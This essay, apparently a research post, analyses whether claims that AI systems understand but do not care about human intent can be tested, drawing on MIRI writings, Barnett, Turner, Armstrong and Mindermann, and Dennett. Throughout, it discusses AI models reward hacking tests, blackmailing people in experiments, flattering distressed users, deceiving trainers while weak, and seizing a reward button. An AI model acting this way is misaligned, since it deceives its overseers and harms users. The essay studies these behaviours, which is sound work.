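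Barnett and colleagues have a better objection to the supplement's use of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules. There is no particular reason to think that a superintelligence will mostly face inputs chosen to trip it up. The objection doesn't extend to Grok, whose prompt came from its own company, as S.K. notes, or to the deluded users, who weren't attacking the model.

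Yudkowsky and Soares say that when AIs go wrong, they usually do so in ways that people don't. Their own analogy rather weakens this claim, since John is a man and we can easily imagine him. S.K. offers GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as an example of an alien drive, because it had users posting messages about spirals on Reddit and Claude models seemed to share it. The obsession is odd, but people who write about mysticism are fond of spirals too, and the models learned from their writing.

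Even if the critics are right about where the behaviour comes from, their explanation isn't very reassuring. Sornette and colleagues argue that a language model learns from treaties, lawsuits and hard bargaining as well as from everyday kindness. They describe blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary negotiation, which models reproduce when one side has leverage, the stakes are high and there are few alternatives. Training with human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but doesn't erase the others. They conclude that dangerous behaviour does not require "radically alien objectives". S.K. argues that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism.

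Two readers disagreed about whether the proponents need the idea that AI is "alien". One, commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, called it a red herring, because a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply by wanting things that the rest of us don't. The other answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on it, and that an argument without it would no longer be theirs.

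Yudkowsky and Soares seem to need the claim that an AI's desires would be "alien" for only part of their argument. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice, and that a handful of humanlike drives wouldn't be enough. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would give us the same "best" day over and over. They need the claim to answer the hope that an AI trained on human writing will end up with human desires and values.

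Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that alien motives are a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but adds that flawed human motives are a problem there too. He answers that developers don't have to build such an AI, and that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The narrower claim, that understanding intent supplies no motive to follow it, requires only that the AI's motives be unintended, whether or not they are alien. One example would be a model that knew its developers disapproved of flattery but flattered people out of something very like human vanity.

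### Testable compared with what?

People have done almost everything, so the theory that AIs have human drives is compatible with both the cookies and the poison. If that theory is also hard to refute, it seems unfair for critics to complain only about the theory that they have alien drives.

In the discussion of Barnett's 2024 complaint, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, apparently also said that a theory is untestable only relative to a rival, which is the point of the burning-room example. He added that the rival's supporters should honestly say that they find their own theory more plausible to begin with and don't expect to see anything soon that would change their minds. He thought MIRI's theories and the more hopeful ones do make the same predictions until it is almost too late, which is unfortunate for us but doesn't make either less likely.

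He did think the complaint could be useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything their audience wouldn't already expect, while good forecasters look for disagreements to bet on. By this standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual, though below some others who worry about AI.

Martin Randall, another participant, replied with three theories about the sky. The first implies that it is green, the second that it isn't, and the third that it could be either. Looking up could refute either of the first two, but nothing could refute the third. Kokotajlo objected that by such a strict standard all the main theories of cosmology are unfalsifiable, because they allow a tiny chance of any experience. Randall thought that background assumptions could solve this problem, and he restated his point by saying that a theory that allows everything its rivals allow,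 and predicts nothing new, runs less risk of being refuted than they do.

Suppose the third theory gives green and not-green an equal chance. A blue sky then has a probability of 1 on the second theory and 0.5 on the third, so seeing one doubles the odds in favour of the second over the third. After ten such independent observations, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024. Kokotajlo is therefore right that evidence can count against a permissive theory, provided that it has a rival and its supporters attach probabilities to what it allows. Randall is also right that such a theory can't gain much, because whatever colour the sky turns out to be, a theory that predicted that colour will do better.

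Kokotajlo's symmetry protects claims about AIs far stronger than today's, to the extent that both sides expect to see the same things until then. It isn't needed for edge cases, because "it's easy to make AIs robustly nice" and "their niceness is brittle" predict different rates of failure. Randall's point is more useful there. He noticed that MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, predicted, for example, that an AI can be charismatic, which no number of uncharismatic chatbots would refute. "Edge cases can bring out bad conduct" is the same sort of claim. The 2025 cases support it, but better behaviour would not have refuted it. The claim that edge cases usually bring out bad conduct is easier to refute, and would be easier still if it included a number.

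Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the riskier claim when they predict a game of whack-a-mole, in which companies suppress one kind of bad behaviour and another appears. But they add that this will last only until AIs are smart enough to fake the behaviour engineers are looking for. Both new failures and an end to failures would fit that forecast. To rule anything out, they would have to say roughly when they expect the change, or how to tell faked good behaviour from genuine good behaviour.

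## Whether the claim was changed after language models behaved well

GPT-4, released in 2023, usually gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some critics thought this counted against the views of MIRI, whose writers had spent years telling stories about machines that cause disasters by taking wishes literally. The writers replied that they had always expected AIs to understand us and had only doubted that AIs would care. Their critics accused them of changing their claim. Many of the older texts are still online, with dates, so this charge is easier to check than most of the two sides' disagreements.

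### Barnett's argument

Barnett made the most careful version of the charge in October 2023. He said several times that MIRI had not expected AIs to misunderstand human values, and he agreed that its writers had always seen making an AI care as a further difficulty. His argument is about *value specification*, which means producing a usable function or procedure for telling which outcomes humans would judge good. An AI could understand our values without giving us such a function or procedure, because it might lie or stay silent when we asked.

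The argument has five steps:

1. MIRI's writers treated value specification as a hard problem, separate from making an AI care about the result.
2. They thought it was hard mainly because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good and which are bad, in words they can read, nearly as well as an ordinary person could.
4. So value specification, at least to an ordinary human standard, is turning out to be easier than MIRI's writers expected.
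5. People who expected two hard problems, and then see one of them get easier, should be more optimistic than they were.

Nothing here implies that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the remaining problem is easy. Barnett thought a complete solution would probably require a far better understanding of neural networks' inner workings than anyone had.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained these ideas, had an article on the complexity of value. It granted that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right goal were simple to encode, but said the task would be hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

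Someone could object to the third step that a superintelligence would need better guidance than an ordinary person's opinions. Barnett answered that MIRI's own writers had used ordinary judgement as the standard. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the device lacks information about what the rescuer would have minded. Yudkowsky's examples include whether it would be all right for the family dog to die while fetching a fireman, and whether it would count as a rescue if only the mother's head survived, to be frozen. Ordinary people and GPT-4 can both answer such questions, though people hesitate somewhat over the second.

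When Barnett pressed Soares on this, Soares denied that ordinary people can directly name anything a superintelligence could safely pursue as hard as it can, but he thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly. This standard is stricter than the one in the parable, though it may be the right one for a superintelligence.

### Phoning a friend

Yudkowsky began his reply by denying that he had ever thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting people. Barnett had not accused him of thinking this, but the rest of the reply does address Barnett's argument. Yudkowsky said that human wishes have many hidden parts, which matters because all of them have to get into the AI's preferences. Nobody has a reliable way of putting anything there, so more can go wrong when there are more parts to put in. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual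 motion machine. The machine might well need them, but better bearings shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about perpetual motion.

In one reader's summary, Yudkowsky argues that human values are a small target and that an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett argues that a program can now describe that target briefly, with an instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

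Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good would also be short. He added that we have had telephones for a long time and nobody thinks they solved part of the problem. He asked what specifically people could do with GPT-4 that would justify much more optimism.

Other readers said the comparison was unfair. A stranger on the phone doesn't know the context, couldn't absorb all of it if you explained it, and is too slow to consult about every decision. A language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and can use all the information that system has. Developers also already had a use for a model's moral judgement. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles, and developers use its verdicts to train a model. A language model can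 grade a million training examples, which is far too many to discuss with a moral philosopher by phone.

This is a good answer to Bensinger, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because a grader's verdicts influence a network's motives but don't fully determine them. Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to this point in a later exchange under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Barnett argued that with a good enough function, developers would only have to make the AI care about that function, which is much simpler to point to than everything humans value. Yudkowsky replied that the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision because, he said, judging an answer tends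 to be easier than producing one, and supervisors can use tools that have no goals of their own.

Another participant, who had no interest in who had said what, explained why a short description might not help. Suppose that training favours goals that are simple to pick out, given what the network already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances:

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to pick the goal out

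Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 30 bits to pick out "what the developers want" and 20 to pick out "what the grader rewards". The second goal is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. If the network comes to understand people better, both descriptions might get 15 bits shorter, and the second goal would still be 1,024 times as likely. Better understanding makes intent a likelier goal only if it shortens the description of intent more than the descriptions of its rivals, and GPT-4's good answers to moral questions don't show whether it does.

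The calculation is awkward for MIRI as well as for Barnett. MIRI's writers had stressed the complexity of human values for years. If only the difference between the two goals matters, that complexity matters much less than they suggested, because the network has already learned most of it by predicting text.

### What MIRI had written earlier

Both sides can quote Bensinger's 2013 essay. Its title, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, is close to what proponents say today, and in it he states plainly that a superintelligence would understand our wishes. But when he rejected "do what I mean" as a shortcut, he wrote that understanding meaning in general might turn out to be ten thousand separate problems. He added that it is easy to reward a machine for getting smarter and hard to reward it for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers have since trained language models to give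 better answers to such dilemmas, at least by ordinary human standards, without first working out a theory of meaning.

Barnett also noticed that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. "It knows but doesn't care" describes both that genie and a trained model that is given a perfectly good instruction and does something else, so it is easy to miss that the argument has changed.

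Soares gave both versions of the argument in a talk at Google, which he published as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* (2017). His main example came from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares imagined the spell as a program that scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full and looks for actions with a high expected score. One fault is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Another is that the broom has a reason to keep fetching water after the cauldron is full, because even when it is 99.9 per cent sure of that, it can always become slightly surer by adding more in case there is a leak.

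Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the serious question was how to make sure "the objectives we've specified are correct". That question is the value specification problem, so it supports Barnett's reading. Bensinger said in 2023 that the cauldron example was meant to show how hard it is to turn even a small task into a goal that is harmless when something pursues it to the limit, and that it had never been about whether an AI would understand the word "fill". He describes the second fault fairly, but the first is a failure to write down what Mickey wanted.

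In the same talk, however, Soares discussed people who thought vague English instructions would be enough because a smarter-than-human AI would probably understand English. He replied, as Bensinger had in 2013, that what the AI learned about human concepts would not necessarily "leak out" into its objective. He added that an AI does worse by its own standards if its beliefs are false, so it has a reason to correct them, but it has no such reason to correct a wrong goal. Bensinger made the same point to Barnett's readers six years later, writing that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences.

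1a3orn objected that this depends on the training. Developers can give bad conduct a low score, just as they can with bad physics, and they can correct finer mistakes as a model improves. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and does what its programmers want as a means to that, so nothing in training would correct it. The example doesn't show whether training tends to produce such an AI.

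The 2017 talk, given six years before GPT-4, already contains the present form of the argument, which is about learned goals. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that if developers treat an AI as a black box and train it to do well at some objective, they should by default expect it to end up with a goal that matches theirs closely in training and "sharply diverges" in some new environments. He also said that nobody could write out human values by hand, any more than they could write out what a cat looks like, and that an AI would have to learn them.

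### An early charge of incoherence

The idea that an AI might know what we mean and ignore it was already familiar when Loosemore (2014) argued, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, that this whole family of scenarios is logically incoherent. In the example in his title, an AI meant to make people happy plans to put them all on a dopamine drip. Its programmers tell it that the plan conflicts with what they intended and must come from a design error. The AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong, its abstract concepts are fuzzy, and new information can overturn old conclusions. Loosemore said the scenario makes sense only if the AI then replies "I don't care". He did not believe a coherent intelligence could be so rigid about its own conclusions, and he expected the AI to notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safer.

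The objection fails because the AI doesn't have to believe its plan is what the programmers wanted. It can agree that they made a mistake and still rank outcomes by the rule they gave it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gave a human parallel. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent, and they aren't being illogical.

But Loosemore was right to be suspicious of the kind of machine in these stories. They assume an AI that reasons with explicit logical statements and maximises an explicit utility function, and he pointed out that nobody had ever built one with anything like general intelligence. He contrasted it with the design of about seven billion existing people, in whom a very large number of weak constraints together settle each decision. He expected the values of such a system to depend much more on context, so that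 no single wrong line of code could ruin everything. Present-day language models are much closer to this design. The coin agent showed that a goal spread across a network can still be the wrong goal, but the flooding broom is a poor guide to how such a system would go wrong.

### How much should have changed

Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers treated value specification as a serious difficulty and that language models have made it smaller. The writers are right that they didn't invent the gap between knowing and caring to explain GPT-4 away. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues did acknowledge that the two of them had not predicted AI would be so good with language so early, before it could match humans at science in general. He said this had changed some of their models of AI.

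The timing matters because an AI that understands us only once it is superintelligent can't help anyone build the first superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky had once praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett took this as some evidence that Yudkowsky expected AI to understand language too late for it to be useful. Another reader thought the remark was only about how quickly superintelligence would follow language understanding, though it could easily have been about both.

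How much more optimistic someone should be depends on how hard they had thought each problem was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proponent in 2016 gave value specification a 30 per cent chance of being solved in time and, if it was, gave developers a 10 per cent chance of making an AI care about the result. The proponent's estimate of overall success was 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. If value specification is then solved, the estimate rises to 10 per cent, a large improvement but still a grim forecast. If the proponent had been 90 per cent sure that value specification would be solved, the estimate would rise only from 9 per cent to 10 per cent.

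MIRI's writers never gave such figures in the older texts, so nobody can work out how much they should have changed their views. Soares has written that he long thought most of the problem was directing a powerful AI at any goal at all, which would make the change small. Yudkowsky counted language models as a small reason for optimism, because people might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. But he thought the success of deep learning in general was a much larger reason for pessimism, because the systems it produces are so opaque.

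### A comment from 2013

Proponents have better evidence that they foresaw good behaviour than they usually cite. In a comment under Bensinger's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he was very concerned about the number of flawed designs that "appear to operate well while the AI is in subhuman mode". His example was an AI trained with a reward button, which works well as long as the AI can't outwit its trainers. Later the AI has a reason to assure them that the button has made it moral, as their theory predicted. Once it is superintelligent, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. Loosemore quotes a similar passage from 2008, in which Yudkowsky described an AI that works fine during development and becomes catastrophic after it is smarter than its programmers.

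So proponents began to discount good behaviour before they saw any. Ten years before GPT-4, Yudkowsky expected that AIs with bad goals would often behave well while they were weak. But this means that good behaviour from a weak AI was about as likely if his theory was true as if it was false (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Such behaviour was never going to be much evidence against his theory, and he can't claim GPT-4's good behaviour as a successful prediction either.

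The comment does limit this, because it is about AIs less capable than people. Yudkowsky expected the motive for concealment to appear when an AI was close to human level, after its makers had occasionally needed to correct its mistakes. If AIs well beyond that level kept passing up opportunities to benefit from deceiving their makers, his expectation would have been wrong. But he gave no probability for it and didn't say how to tell when an AI had reached that level.

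### When a revision is sound

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a standard for cases like this. He observed that scientists rarely drop a theory at the first contrary result. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core of ideas they refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions they are willing to change. Changing the belt is respectable if it leads to new predictions that could turn out false, and better still if some of them come true. A programme degenerates when its defenders keep adjusting it only to accommodate what has already happened. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so a period of degeneration doesn't prove that its core is wrong.

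The hard core is the claim that understanding what people want doesn't supply a motive to do it. The protective belt includes the account of where an AI's goals come from, and proponents changed that account when they moved from written goals to learned dispositions.

That change was sound by Lakatos's standard because it led to a new prediction, that correct rewards can still produce the wrong goal, which the coin experiment confirmed four years after Soares gave his talk. Proponents deserve only limited credit, because machine-learning researchers already knew that networks often fail in unfamiliar situations. But the experiment could have gone against the prediction, since the coin agent might have flailed about instead of skilfully pursuing a different goal.

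Proponents have a weaker case when they say that GPT-4 merely predicts what people value. The point is fair and protects the core from an apparent counterexample, but it doesn't lead to a new prediction unless someone adds what a model that did care would do differently. Barnett asked Soares for something like that, an ability that humans have and models would still lack by, say, 2028. Soares eventually suggested training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the sort of indirect answer that people worried about AI later proposed, such as having the machine work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

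Someone with enough text from before 1990 could test this prediction, though Soares himself said that it tests the relevant ability only tangentially. Barnett had also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AIs would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people can. Both offers are about how well a model can work out what is good, and a model could do that very well without caring about the answer.

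## What "goal" must mean for behaviour to count as evidence

A bet on whether a model can pick out good outcomes is about what the model knows. To test whether it cares, people first have to agree on what they are testing for, which is hard because the word "goal" can mean several things. Suppose a company trains a coding model by running tests on the programs it writes, and the model learns to write programs that pass the tests but are useless for anything else. People who say the model's goal is to pass the tests could be describing how the company scores programs, what the model does, or what happens inside it. They might also mean nothing specific.

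### Four meanings

The *graded standard* is whatever the grader scored, in this case the number of tests passed. Even before the model exists, anyone can compare this standard with the developers' intent by reading the tests and running some bad programs through them.

The *pattern of conduct* is everything the model does or would do, including in situations nobody has tried. In this sense, the model's goal is to pass the tests if it would keep writing programs that pass them even when the programs don't work. Nobody can observe the whole pattern, but researchers can sample it.

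An *inner cause* is a state of the network that makes it choose one action over another. The coding model might contain a representation of "the tests will pass", and the cheating might stop when researchers weaken that representation. Two models could behave alike but have different inner causes.

An *after-the-fact goal* is whatever the model turns out to do. If a model cheats until Tuesday and then stops, its after-the-fact goal was to cheat until Tuesday. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Some utility function gives its highest score to exactly those twitches, so the creature maximises that function perfectly, and by the same reasoning everything has an after-the-fact goal.

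| Meaning of "goal" | What would confirm divergence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Graded standard | The grader scores an unintended output above the intended one | Intended outputs score highest wherever anyone checks |
| Pattern of conduct | The model often acts against intent that it can describe, across a fair sample of edge cases | It rarely does so, in a large and varied sample |
| Inner cause | A state that represents something other than intent steers its choices | A state that represents intent steers them, in unfamiliar situations too |
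| After-the-fact goal | Any conduct fits | Nothing |

"Refute" here means "make very improbable", because nobody can check every case. The question of what inside a model causes its behaviour may also have no clear answer. If the behaviour comes from a collection of separate habits, no single internal state controls it, and we can compare only the behaviour itself with human intent.

### A score is not a motive

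The graded standard and the inner cause are easy to confuse, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) attacks this confusion. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were presumably about trash. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any computations about it.

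Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but says that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. In the coin game, that included going right.

If Turner is right, the quality of the grader used in training doesn't show whether the model's motive is good. Proponents can't conclude that a model wants to fool tests just because its tests were easy to fool, and critics can't conclude that it is kind just because training rewarded kindness.

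Another essay, *Two notions of a goal*, draws a similar distinction between success metrics and target states. It points out that an agent whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns. People do both at once, which may be why we tend to confuse the two when we talk about machines.

Turner limited his argument to one family of training methods and said he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. This was a large gap, because a language model has already read about rewards before it is trained with them. He has since dropped the argument that an agent would start thinking about reward too late for training to strengthen those thoughts, but he still doubts that ordinary training will make reward a model's main aim.

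Turner's essay also usefully defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, like someone who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. This definition is about conduct, and Turner says an agent could fit it without explicitly representing reward. But he also predicts that agents won't "intrinsically and primarily value" reward, which sounds like a claim about inner causes. Giving an agent the forced choice directly tests whether it fits the definition, but tests what it values only with further assumptions.

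### How an argument escapes refutation

A proponent might learn that the coding model's tests were faulty and conclude that the model has the wrong goal. A critic replies that the model has since written a hundred programs for real customers, and they all worked. The proponent says that good behaviour doesn't show what goal produced it. Researchers look inside the model and find nothing like a wish to fool tests. The proponent then says that the goal may be one we wouldn't recognise, and that we will find out what it is when the model is powerful enough.

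None of these replies is foolish, but the meaning of "goal" has changed each time. At first it meant the standard used for grading. When the evidence about conduct was favourable, it came to mean an inner cause, and when the evidence about inner causes was also favourable, it came to mean whatever the model will eventually do. These changes meant that no evidence about the model could count against the conclusion, even though evidence about the tests could support it.

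Critics can do the same thing. They might say that a model cares because developers rewarded it for helpfulness and it is helpful in ordinary use. If it encourages someone's delusion, they can call that an honest mistake, and if it blackmails someone in an experiment, they can call that role-play. Either explanation may be correct in a particular case. But if no conduct would show a lack of care, then "it cares" is also an after-the-fact goal.

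### Why watching is not enough

Even if we use "goal" in only one sense, we can't infer an inner cause directly from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

They describe an agent with three objects. The policy π gives its action in each situation. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, and stands for what the agent wants. The planner p turns wants into actions, with whatever biases and blunders the agent has. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

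p(R) = π

Watching the agent can reveal π at most. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows all of π, for every possible situation. Even then, every reward function has some planner that fits. (The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.)

For a small example, take a chatbot that gives calm users sound advice and flatters distressed ones. At least four explanations fit:

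- It wants users to do well, but reasons badly when they are distressed.
- It wants to advise the calm and flatter the distressed, and does both perfectly.
- It wants users to do badly, and is so hopeless at getting what it wants that it usually helps them.
- It wants nothing and acts by reflex.

All four predict the same action in every situation, so no behaviour can be evidence for one over another. The malicious bungler is the well-meaning chatbot with the signs of both its planner and its reward function reversed. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel.

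Scientists would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the malicious bungler is about as simple as the well-meaning chatbot. The reflex and the perfect flatterer are even simpler, since a few extra lines turn any program for the policy into either of them. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to record exactly where the agent's reasoning goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

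This weakens claims about motive more than claims about conduct. Under all four explanations, the chatbot flatters distressed users, which its developers don't want. An observer who knew the whole policy could therefore establish that the chatbot's conduct diverges from what its developers intend without determining why.

But the explanations predict different behaviour once the chatbot gets better at reasoning. The well-meaning chatbot would stop flattering people in distress, while the malicious one would stop helping anybody. This difference matters most to proponents because they are worried about much more capable systems, but it can't be settled by observing today's behaviour alone.

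### What breaks the tie

Inferring goals from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People constantly rely on them when judging each other, and often reach the same conclusions.

People disagree about how many assumptions it takes. In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plainer version of the result, a reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. They thought this was enough to rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong replied that any one absurd explanation is easy to exclude, but that a great many remain, and excluding them all amounts to writing out the sensible explanation by hand. The reader still thought that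 a few rough constraints might be enough.

Armstrong seems right if the aim is to describe human wants precisely enough to hand the description to a superintelligence. Telling a caring model from a diverging one requires less precision, and the reader's approach is more promising there. It would help to assume that a model is better than chance at getting what it wants, which excludes the malicious bungler, and that its wants are much shorter to describe than a full list of its actions, which excludes the perfect flatterer. Its wants must also stay the same between the test and ordinary use, or the test is weak evidence about anything beyond itself. Another reader proposed combining competence with simplicity, then noticed that this tends to pick out things an agent wants only as a means.

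Looking inside an agent can also distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. In a poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only with four tens. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she probably will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If you could read her procedure, you would see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that, and the quantities inside a neural network don't come with labels.

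Even a complete program may not be enough to determine an agent's goal. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. The agent might prefer the first button and be coerced into pressing the second, it might prefer the second and have been waiting for the freedom to press it, or the switch might change what it prefers. Similarly, when a prompt turns a polite chatbot abusive, the prompt could have overridden the chatbot's goal, revealed it or replaced it. Alice's program was informative because it contained something like a belief about who would win, which the button-presser's program lacks.

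### The glass in its packing

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass that survives being struck because it is wrapped in packing material, yet still seems fragile. This example counts against the obvious explanation of fragility, which is that a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Philosophers call the packing a *masker* because it prevents the breaking without removing the fragility.

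A model's disposition to act against human intent could also be masked. A filter might block its output, it might lack the tools to do anything harmful, or it might hold back when its input looks like a test. A test that finds no such behaviour therefore counts against divergence only with the auxiliary assumption that nothing was masking the disposition.

Proponents often make this point, but critics can make a matching one. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but the cause is that person and not fragility. Bad conduct might likewise come from an experiment's setup if the model is told to be ruthless or put in a situation that reads like a thriller. Both sides therefore have a reasonable basis for discounting results they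 don't like.

A test can also change the thing it tests. Philosophers imagine a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live when anyone touches it. Similarly, if developers keep training a model during a test, the training may produce the behaviour they observe.

We can say that a fragile glass survived a blow because it was packed, as long as someone can check for the packing. Some philosophers define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck under standard conditions. Others object that, with enough exceptions, this only says that the glass would break unless it didn't. "The model would betray us if it had a real opportunity" is just as empty if the only sign of a real opportunity is a betrayal. So is "a caring model behaves well under normal conditions" if any bad behaviour is taken to show that conditions weren't normal.

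The philosophers Manley and Wasserman give a more useful account, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where it is struck. A glass can then be fragile even if packing would protect it in a few of those cases, and one object can be more fragile than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the difficulty that there are infinitely many possible cases and no agreed way of weighting them. People who test models can avoid dealing with infinitely many cases by agreeing on a list of edge cases beforehand. Their result will then hold for that kind of case and may not hold for others.

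Developers can remove some of the obstacles that keep a model from acting on a goal by taking the filters off a copy of the model and giving it tools in a sealed environment. Obstacles within the model, such as its own suspicion, are much harder to remove.

### Goals as good predictions

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that we can attribute goals to a system without first finding them inside it. On his view, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict, across a great many cases, by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. For example, we predict that a chess computer won't take our knight because it would lose its rook and doesn't want to. If such predictions keep succeeding, Dennett sees no further question about whether the computer "really" wants anything.

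This ties goals to the pattern of conduct, but it excludes goals invented to fit behaviour we could already predict. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. But we already knew it would, so attributing the desire gives us no new predictive power.

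"The coding model wants to pass tests" meets Dennett's standard if someone uses it to predict cheating on a new kind of task, and the model then cheats. "The model has strange drives" doesn't meet it until somebody says which drives, and what they will make the model do. To meet the same standard, "the model cares about its users" must predict good conduct where habit or imitation would lead us to expect something else.

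Dennett also allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good and better than any others, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. If a model would never act against its developers' intent in any possible situation, he would see little sense in insisting that it secretly doesn't care. Most proponents could accept this, because they expect that a model that doesn't care would act against that intent in some situation.

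Dennett's view works less well for predicting behaviour in situations unlike any seen so far. He says that if you fill an alarm clock with liquid helium, you should stop asking what it is designed to do and turn to physics. Likewise, treating a model as a helpful assistant may predict its behaviour a million times and then fail in some edge case. A record of good predictions doesn't explain why they were good, and without an explanation it is hard to know how far to trust predictions about new situations.

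Dennett's method also needs assumptions. It starts by treating the system as rational and attributing the desires it ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. There is no agreed list for a language model. But Dennett gives a reason to hope that more varied behaviour narrows the possible interpretations. The state a thermostat uses to track temperature could track the water in a tank if someone attached the device to one. If the device also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit. A language model that writes, codes and gives advice leaves less room for interpretation than an agent that only runs towards a coin.

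### A worked illustration

Suppose both sides agree to test conduct on an agreed list of edge cases. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a caring model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases and a diverging model in 40 per cent, and that the cases are independent.

One clean case has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.60, or 1.65 to 1 in favour of caring. Ten clean cases give

1.65^10 ≈ 150

so they favour caring by about 150 to 1. A thousand ordinary chats, which both kinds of model handle equally well, give 1^1000 = 1 and favour neither. Misbehaviour counts for much more than a clean case. A single instance favours divergence by 0.40 ÷ 0.01, or 40 to 1. Ten clean cases and one bad one still favour caring by nearly 4 to 1, but a second bad one turns this into about 11 to 1 for divergence.

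The figure of 150 depends on the assumptions. If the ten cases are one scenario with the names changed, they may provide little more evidence than a single case. If something masks a diverging model's disposition in a random half of the cases, and the model misbehaves in only 1 per cent of that half, its overall rate of misbehaviour falls to 20.5 per cent. Ten clean cases then favour caring by only 9 to 1. If the disposition is masked in every case, ten clean cases favour neither caring nor divergence.

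The 40 per cent is also open to dispute. A proponent who wants to protect the theory from clean results could say that diverging models misbehave in just 2 per cent of edge cases. Ten clean cases together would then count against divergence by only 1.1 to 1. But one instance of misbehaviour would favour divergence by only 2 to 1, so the proponent could no longer treat it as strong evidence.

### When nothing happens

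This trade-off is unavoidable because, on either hypothesis, the chances of misbehaviour and good behaviour add up to 1. If a diverging model is more likely to misbehave than a caring one, then the caring model is more likely to behave well. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for a theory must therefore count good behaviour as evidence against it, at least a little.

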